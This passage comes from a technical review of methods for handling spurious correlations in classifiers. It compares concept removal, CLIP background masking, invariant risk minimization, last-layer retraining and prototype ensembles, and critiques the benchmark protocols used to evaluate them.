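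In one example, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and s = 1, so its target is 2. Without s, the minimum-norm linear model that fits this example is 2z₁, which ignores z₂. Including s changes the model to z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂ on new examples.

Using s gives perfect predictions if α is 2, because s supplies the missing information about z₂, but it doubles the error on that part of the target if α is −2. The effect of removing s therefore depends on directions that the training data do not cover. It can also differ between groups, since z₂ may vary more in one group than in another.

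Khani and Liang also trained two neural networks to predict whether people in CelebA photographs were wearing lipstick. One network received the photograph and an annotation for earrings, the spurious feature, while the other received only the photograph.

| Group | Share of examples | With earring annotation | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
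| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the annotation lowered average accuracy by one point but raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26. The two groups that lost accuracy were those in which earrings predicted the correct answer. This was a mild form of removal, since any visible earrings remained in the photograph.

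The harm was more troubling in a test on toxic comments, where Khani and Liang replaced identity terms with a neutral token. Accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments containing the word "gay" but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Some comments are abusive only because of the group they mention, so an identity term can be part of the signal. The researchers also found biased annotations, such as a toxic label for a comment that merely called a user gay.

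Removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. On CelebA, accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick was 37.0% when the network received annotations for both hair color and earrings, and 33.3% when it received only the earring annotations.

These networks had only 500 to 1,000 labeled examples. On a dataset of paired digits, the gap between the two models narrowed with more training data, as the theory predicts. Unlabeled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the network with the annotation to label 50,000 more photographs, then added these to the training data for a network without the annotation. Average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.2%, while accuracy for the earrings-only group barely changed, from 59.1% to 58.7%.

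### Masking the background in CLIP

Attention methods face the equivalent problem when a spurious feature is in the same place as the core feature. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tested this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. They divided each image's patches into three clusters, kept one as the object, and blacked out the rest. To save computation, they then processed only half of the patch tokens.

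The table gives worst-group accuracy without retraining the model:

| Dataset | Where the spurious feature is | Original images | Masked and compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 50.8% | 67.3% |
| UrbanCars | background and nearby object | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| CelebA | face | 79.6% | 64.7% |
| MetaShifts | 11 kinds of scene | 86.7% | 52.2% |

When Zawish and Davy masked the images but kept all the tokens, worst-group accuracy was 66.5% on Waterbirds and 65.2% on CelebA, so masking accounts for most of the changes on both datasets. On CelebA, masking cannot remove gender from the face, and it can remove useful parts of the image. Some of the accuracy loss came from using black pixels. In a separate run, black masking lowered worst-group accuracy by 17.0% relative to the original images, while gray masking raised it by 5.9%.

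Zawish and Davy attribute the difference to how closely each patch matches a prompt such as "a photo of a bird". On Waterbirds, background patches matched the prompt better than the bird did, while on CelebA the face matched better than its surroundings. They suggest that birds vary greatly in appearance while their backgrounds are more uniform, so CLIP learns to associate the background with the caption.

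They propose using this difference to predict whether masking will help. Its sign correctly predicted the effect of masking for seven of eight datasets (p = 0.035). One of the seven was a tie, with 0% worst-group accuracy before and after masking. Without it, the result is no longer significant (p = 0.063). The prediction was wrong for MetaShifts with all six versions of CLIP.

A more serious problem is how the method identifies the object. When Zawish and Davy expected a background bias, they chose the cluster that matched the prompt least as the object. They reversed this rule for CelebA. On Waterbirds, the first rule almost guarantees that the background matches the prompt better than the object does, so the sign of the difference partly reflects what they already knew about the dataset.

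Another of their results supports the explanation without relying on this rule. When they kept only the half of the patches that best matched the prompt, worst-group accuracy fell from 50.8% to 18.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 79.6% to 74.0% on CelebA. The best-matching patches on Waterbirds therefore seem to come largely from the background.

### How defenders of removal respond

He, Li and colleagues' method, TC-LEACE, estimates the direction of the spurious feature within each class. For two classes and a binary spurious feature, it removes at most two directions, one for the difference the feature makes within each class. Fitting it requires class and spurious-feature labels for every training example, but applying it to new examples requires neither.

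A test of TC-LEACE used chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the feature to remove was a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost through LEACE. Among images with the same diagnosis, the two methods left amounts of information about the tube that differed by no more than a preset margin, so TC-LEACE improved prediction of the diagnosis but did not clearly remove the tube information better.

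In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose SPLICE, which removes the same direction as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the representation and the label. They prove that preserving this covariance makes no difference if one then refits a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights. In the (s, y) example, both methods leave only a multiple of r.

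SPLICE can affect the result when the classifier is frozen or the refit uses a penalty. In the language model Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.85 and SPLICE to 0.79. For words with a factual gender, such as "waitress", the corresponding factor was 15.7 originally, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. SPLICE therefore retained the factual information but exaggerated its effect.

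*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) instead estimates the directions of the spurious feature and the label together. According to Holstege and colleagues, such methods retain more of the signal but lose the guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the spurious feature.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering the feature s by matching the distributions of the representations, and describes the problem as largely open. Even a perfect solution would not avoid the conflict that He and colleagues prove, because making the representation independent of s overall is the wrong target when s and the label are correlated.

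**One remedy is to balance the data first.** If s and y agree in only half of the data points, the prototypes in the example become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the ordinary projection is correct. In the MultiNLI experiment by Kumar and colleagues, INLP reduced the clean classifier to chance in every case except when the data were uncorrelated.

Khani and Liang prove that removing s can increase the error even when s and the label are balanced, because balance does not determine how s relates to the core features in directions missing from the training data. Balancing the data also requires labels for both features, and a user who has them can refit the last layer instead.

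### Testing for separation beforehand

With a small sample that includes every combination of label and spurious feature, researchers could test each assumption before choosing a method. If the correlation is perfect, they would first have to construct the missing combinations.

To check whether projection can separate s from the class, one can compare the difference in average representation between values of s within a class with the difference between classes at the same value of s. If the two differences point in nearly the same direction, projecting out the first also removes most of the second. In the extreme case, the representation contains only the sum s + y. A value of 0 can then come from either a positive example with s = −1 or a negative one with s = 1, and no later correction can distinguish the two cases.

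If the directions differ, the next step is to apply the projection and try to predict s within each class of held-out data, with both linear and nonlinear classifiers. Kumar and colleagues' clean classifier provides a second check, since the projection should not make it worse or more dependent on s. They measure dependence with a spuriousness score:

|1 − (minority accuracy of the tested classifier) / (minority accuracy of a clean classifier)|

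If these accuracies are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.25.

Sreekumar and Boddeti offer another measure of entanglement. They train features to predict two variables, A and B, then measure the statistical dependence between the two sets of features on data where an intervention has made A and B independent. They divide this dependence by its average after random shuffling, so independent features should score about 1. In their artificial dataset with entangled features and a complex boundary, reliance on the spurious feature always came with strong dependence. Strong dependence also occurred without such reliance, so a high score shows only that a model may rely on the spurious feature.

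For attention methods, the confounder and the signal are separable if changing one region of the image affects only one of them. The core effect percentage measures this if the two parts can be swapped. The method in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) requires only a box around the object. It deletes one image token at a time, records how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls, and divides the average fall for tokens outside the box by the average for those inside.

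A ratio above 1 means the surroundings matter more per token than the object, so masking may help. A low ratio does not rule out a spurious feature inside the box, such as gender in a face. Deleting single tokens can also miss a background cue that many tokens repeat, because the remaining tokens still provide it.

For invariance training, one can measure how often s predicts the label in each environment. If the rate is 90% in all of them, IRM does not penalize a classifier for using s. One can also use a classifier fitted to the balanced sample to check approximately whether the core feature is stable. If it is, examples with the same classifier output should have the same probability of a positive label in every environment.

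## What direct comparisons show

In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a collection of seven existing image datasets with a common tuning procedure for domain-generalization methods. After careful tuning, ordinary training (ERM) and the specialized methods performed about equally well on average, according to *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023). The result made many researchers doubt that objectives such as IRM were worth using.

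One reply is that most of these datasets do not test the case IRM is meant for, in which a feature predicts the label during training but the relation later weakens or reverses. Lynch and colleagues argue that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven with such a correlation. The others test whether a network can classify a new kind of image, such as cartoons after training on photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves asked whether that is possible.

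Lynch and colleagues make the same objection to WILDS. In its satellite-image task, the mix of labels differs between Africa and other regions. The test images are several years newer than the training images, but no correlation reverses between the two sets.

### How validation data change a ranking

Even when a correlation does reverse, IRM can appear no better than ERM if the validation data resemble the training data. The Colored MNIST results of Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this. A trained network's accuracy changes linearly with the share of digits whose color matches the label, so their training and test figures give a rough estimate for any other share:

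| Digits whose color matches the label | ERM | IRM | Higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (as in training) | 87.4% | 70.8% | ERM |
| 50% (balanced) | 54.6% | 69.0% | IRM |
| 10% (as in the test) | 17.1% | 66.9% | IRM |

The ranking changes when color matches the label for about 66% of the validation digits. (The first row comes from images that the networks trained on, so it may be slightly too high.)

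Choosing the IRM penalty λ by validation accuracy favors a value near zero if the validation images come from the training environments, and this makes IRM nearly the same as ERM. A tie between tuned IRM and tuned ERM may then result from the tuning rule.

A balanced validation set would make the choice fairer without using test data.

### Spawrious and the methods that align features

Lynch and colleagues built Spawrious to provide the reversal they found missing elsewhere. It contains 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and discarded those whose automatic captions lacked keywords such as "dog".

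In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own background. For example, 97% of bulldogs are in the desert in one training environment and 87% in the other. The rest are on a beach, a background that all four breeds share. At test time, every bulldog is on dirt, which was the labradors' background during training.

In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share a pair of backgrounds. In the hardest version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on a beach in one environment and in snow in the other, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains in the first and in the desert in the second. The two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds at test time.

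Lynch and colleagues compared six methods on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. They tuned the learning rate and weight penalty for ERM in 20 random trials, then the additional settings of each other method in 10. They selected models by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. CausIRL and MMD-AAE, like CORAL, align the distributions of features between environments. The table gives average test accuracy over three versions of each type, or over all six:

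| Method | ResNet-18, all versions | ResNet-50, all versions | ResNet-50, one-to-one | ResNet-50, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1% | 70.2% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| Group DRO | 63.5% | 72.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% |
| IRM | 60.6% | 71.9% | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| CORAL | 70.8% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 71.5% |
| CausIRL | 70.5% | 77.2% | 82.8% | 72.6% |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9% | 70.2% | 75.6% | 64.8% |

The methods' results differ much more here than on DomainBed. CORAL and CausIRL beat ERM by about seven points with either ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, but other rankings depend on the architecture. MMD-AAE was the best with ResNet-18 but nearly tied with ERM for last place with ResNet-50. On the medium many-to-many version, IRM was the worst of the six methods with ResNet-18, at 42.4%, and the best with ResNet-50, at 67.8%.

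Two features of the set-up make the comparison less clear. Lynch and colleagues assigned difficulty levels by how well an ERM network did, which may put ERM at a disadvantage on the hard versions. Every method also reached 98% to 99% accuracy on data like the training data, so their selection rule had little basis for separating good settings from bad ones.

Lynch and colleagues expect methods such as IRM to detect the spurious correlation because of the change from 97% to 87%, but a classifier that uses only the background satisfies the IRM constraint. In both environments, every dog in the desert is a bulldog and a dog on the beach is equally likely to be any of the four breeds, so the best prediction for each background is the same in both.

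The frequency of each background does change, with the share of beach pictures rising from 3% to 13%. Feature alignment penalizes such a difference, which may explain why CORAL did well on the one-to-one versions. V-REx would also penalize a background-only classifier, whose loss rises from 0.04 in the first environment to 0.18 in the second.

The many-to-many versions have a similar limitation. In the hardest one, images with a beach or snow always show a bulldog or dachshund, and images with mountains or desert always show a labrador or corgi. This rule holds in both environments, so IRM gives a model no incentive to reject it. Spawrious is therefore useful for testing robustness to new backgrounds, but it tests IRM's central idea poorly.

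### Attention and invariance on NICO

*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* compares its attention module, CaaM, with three invariance methods (IRM, risk extrapolation, or REx, and Unshuffle). Unshuffle trains one classifier per environment and penalizes differences between their weights. The researchers tested the methods on their own difficult split of NICO and on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 real photographs that standard ImageNet classifiers misclassify. Mixup, a simple augmentation method that blends pairs of images and their labels, is another baseline.

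| Method | NICO, ResNet-18 | NICO, T2T-ViT-7 | ImageNet-A, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-A, T2T-ViT-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.6% | 35.6% | 33.7% | 31.3% |
| Mixup | 41.5% | 34.3% | 37.7% | 30.7% |
| IRM | 41.5% | 34.4% | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| REx | 41.2% | 33.5% | 33.2% | 29.2% |
| Unshuffle | 43.0% | 36.0% | 34.4% | 28.6% |
| CaaM, same environments | 45.8% | 37.5% | 35.6% | 32.0% |
| CaaM, its own partition | 46.6% | 37.6% | 38.6% | 32.4% |

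IRM and REx did slightly worse than ERM in every column, and CaaM did better. The most informative comparison is between Unshuffle and CaaM with the same environments, because both train with the same penalty on classifier weights. CaaM's 2.8-point lead on NICO with ResNet-18 therefore probably comes from its attention maps. However, on ImageNet-A with ResNet-18, Mixup beat this version of CaaM by two points without using any environments.

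*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* uses its own split of NICO, so the researchers must have run the baselines themselves, but the paper gives no rule for tuning them. IRM's result also depends on its environments, which the researchers formed by sorting the images by context and cutting the list into equal parts, four by default. The most common context differs between animals (for example, grass for dogs and snow for cats), so the parts probably contained different proportions of each animal. IRM can reject core features when class proportions differ between environments.

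In another experiment, the invariance methods' accuracy was fairly stable with two to four parts but dropped sharply when every context formed its own environment. The researchers attribute the drop to animals missing from some contexts. IRM's deficit on NICO may therefore be due as much to the environments as to the objective.

### Prototypes and last-layer retraining

SubpopBench, a benchmark that Yang, Zhang, Katabi and Ghassemi published in 2023, covers spurious correlations, rare classes, rare attributes, and attributes that appear only at test time. As To and colleagues report, its results showed that most methods benefit greatly from a small amount of group-labeled data, and that none clearly beats ERM when the test attributes are new.

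To and colleagues used the benchmark's datasets to compare their ensemble of class prototypes with Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which refits the last layer. The networks were ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The table gives worst-group accuracy with and without group labels in the validation data that both methods train on:

| Dataset | ERM | DFR, no labels | Prototypes, no labels | DFR, labels | Prototypes, labels |
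|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 86.3% | 87.7% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 64.4% | 69.9% | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 63.8% | 69.3% | 63.8% | 74.8% |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 81.4% | 84.1% | 81.5% | 87.9% |

The prototypes did better than DFR on all five datasets when both methods had the same information. On CelebA, the prototypes led by 8.2 points when neither method had group labels, but DFR led by 4.4 points when only DFR had them.

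The prototype method may have used group labels after all. To and colleagues write that they chose all settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels unless they treated each class as a group in that experiment.

Another experiment compared linear and prototype ensembles of equal size on the same kind of balanced subsets, which is a more direct test of prototypes against ordinary last layers. The prototype ensemble did better on every dataset. On NICO++, a larger relative of NICO, the linear ensemble had a worst-group accuracy of zero, while the prototype ensemble reached 50.0%. All three repetitions of the prototype experiment gave exactly 50.0%, so the smallest groups in NICO++ may contain only a few images.

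Training the underlying network differently sometimes mattered more than the choice of method. To and colleagues trained a second ERM network for longer and with stronger image augmentation. On CheXpert, the chest X-ray dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.6%, and adding prototypes then raised it only to 76.8%. On CivilComments, the new network scored 69.4% alone and 68.9% with prototypes.

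The CheXpert jump may have another cause besides augmentation and longer training. Average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.4%, almost the same as for methods that balance the classes. Whatever the cause, comparing the prototypes only with the first ERM network would greatly overestimate their benefit.

### When results come from different papers

To and colleagues took most of their baseline results from SubpopBench or from the original papers. This is common practice, but the same method can score very differently under different protocols. Waterbirds is a clear case:

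| Source of the results | ERM | Group DRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 91.4% | 16.5 points |
| SubpopBench, as quoted by Park and colleagues | 69.1% | 78.6% | 9.5 points |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.6 points |

A new method with 91% worst-group accuracy looks no better than Group DRO if researchers copy 91.4% as the Group DRO result, but more than 12 points better if they copy 78.6%.

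Park and colleagues mix copied and new results within single rows of their main table. They propose SCER, which discourages the classifier from relying on differences between group averages within a class. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 86.7% on MetaShift. Two of its competitors, PDE and ElRep, have this pattern:

| Method | Waterbirds (copied) | CelebA (copied) | MetaShift (run by Park and colleagues) |
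|---|---|---|---|
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| ElRep | 88.8% | 91.4% | 72.1% |
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% (copied) |

PDE and ElRep both beat ERM by about 20 points or more on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the numbers come from earlier papers, but do worse than ERM on MetaShift. Park and colleagues also ran both methods on Colored MNIST, where PDE beat ERM by 42 points and ElRep beat it by about 16. The methods may be unsuitable for MetaShift or may have needed more tuning, and the table doesn't show which. It would therefore be unwise to choose a method for a new task by its rank on Waterbirds or CelebA. A benchmark with a similar kind of bias, similar group sizes and the same available labels is a better guide.

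### Shifts in data provenance

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a single protocol. It examines text classifiers trained on data from two sources, where the label is more common in one than in the other. For example, researchers may have selected one hospital's notes because they mention drug abuse. A classifier can then learn to associate that hospital's writing style with drug abuse, and will overestimate how common drug abuse is once the hospital supplies ordinary notes.

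Tan and colleagues resampled the data so that this correlation reverses between training and test. Both labels and both sources are equally frequent overall, but in the training data 80% of examples from one source are positive, compared with 20% from the other. In the test data, these percentages are swapped.

They ran 18 methods themselves, with 16 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset. They chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data and repeated the training with five random seeds. The three main tasks were to detect drug abuse in clinical notes (SHAC), to predict death in hospital (MIMIC) and to detect hate speech. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the reversed test data for a selection of the methods:

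| Method | SHAC | MIMIC | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| CORAL | 85% | 40% | 49% | 58% |
| JTT | 87% | 38% | 49% | 58% |
| DFR | 85% | 35% | 58% | 60% |
| LISA | 87% | 42% | 56% | 62% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

Simple balancing did best. Downsampling and upsampling are other names for group subsampling and group reweighting, respectively, where each group is a combination of source and label. Downsampling keeps only 40% of the data here. LISA blends examples from different sources or classes, which may also balance the data implicitly. IRM's two-point lead over ERM is within the variation between seeds. Tan and colleagues found the same general pattern on three more datasets, where the attribute was sex, race or genre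 rather than source.

Even the best result on MIMIC, 47%, is worse than random guessing. ERM still performed poorly when the reversed test data was used to choose the best point to stop training.

These figures are probably not comparable with other worst-group accuracies. Tan and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy changes almost linearly with the strength of the correlation in the test data. If their groups were combinations of source and label, resampling the test data would change only the sizes of the groups and not the accuracy within them, so the groups are more likely to be whole sources or whole classes.

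### Why the results for IRM still conflict

Tan and colleagues see their result as continuing the pattern in DomainBed and SubpopBench, where specialized methods also brought small and inconsistent gains. They also answer the objection that the correlation in earlier benchmarks never reverses, but their test is open to a different objection because the environments they give to IRM are the two sources themselves.

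As in the earlier example of two hospitals with different scanners, a classifier that only identifies the source can avoid the IRM penalty. It is right 80% of the time in both sources and has the same loss in each, so Group DRO has no worse source to emphasize. (According to the toolkit's formulas, Group DRO used the sources as groups, not the combinations of source and label.)

Grunenwald and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about IRM in the same year, with gains of up to 58 points. But they built environments that differed in the strength of the spurious correlation, and they chose λ by accuracy on the reversed test data, whereas Tan and colleagues used validation data. The two studies are therefore compatible. IRM can remove a known bias when someone constructs suitable environments, but treating each data source as an environment may achieve little.

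The environments do not explain all of the weak results. Conditional domain-adversarial training (CDANN) is designed to hide the source only among examples with the same label, as theory recommends for this problem, but it averaged just 56%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the features that indicate a text's source may be inseparable from those that indicate its label.

DFR may also have been at a disadvantage because the toolkit refits the last layer on a balanced subset of the training data, while Kirichenko and colleagues found that DFR works better with data the network has not seen. The main comparison omits back-door adjustment, although the toolkit includes it and Tan and colleagues recommend it for classifiers that are sensitive to such shifts.

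The most practical advice from the direct comparisons is to vary the correlation in the test data before deployment and plot the decline in accuracy. The strength of that correlation explained between 86% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on the three main datasets, while accuracy on data like the training data did not predict performance after the shift.

### A test that would include every family

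None of these comparisons covers all four families of methods. The NICO table has attention and invariance methods, the SubpopBench table has prototypes and last-layer retraining, and the provenance study has invariance methods and last-layer retraining. Chew and Wang's experiments, described earlier, compare attention with last-layer retraining and Group DRO. None of them compares prototypes with IRM or attention.

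A modified version of Spawrious could allow both families of methods to be compared on the same dataset. It would place dogs that are not on their breed's usual background on the other breeds' usual backgrounds, rather than on a shared beach. If 97% of each breed were on its own background in one environment and 87% in the other, a dog in the desert would be a bulldog with probability 97% in the first environment and 87% in the second. IRM could then detect the change, and last-layer retraining would have examples of every combination of breed and background.

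The experiment needs at least three variants. The first suits every family, and each of the other two removes an assumption that one family depends on:

- **Background bias of varying strength.** The background is separate from the dog and its correlation with breed differs between environments, so all the methods have a chance.
- **Background bias of constant strength.** The correlation is 92% in both environments. IRM should lose its advantage, while attention and last-layer retraining should be unaffected.
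- **Bias inside the dog.** Fur color replaces the background as the spurious feature. Attention to the dog should no longer help, but IRM should still work if the correlation varies between environments.

In a fair comparison, every method would start from the same two networks, one pretrained and one trained from scratch, because last-layer retraining depends heavily on the pretrained features. Each method would also have the same number of tuning trials and the same balanced validation set. An additional ERM network should train on both the ordinary data and this validation set, to measure how much of DFR's or the prototypes' gain comes from extra data.

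The researchers should select models in two ways, by accuracy on data like the training data and by worst-group accuracy on part of the balanced set. They should report accuracy over a range of test correlations, with several random seeds. If IRM failed to beat ERM in the first variant even with balanced validation data, neither unsuitable environments nor the tuning rule could explain the failure. If last-layer retraining matched the best method in all three variants with both networks, there would be little reason to use a more complicated method when balanced data are available.
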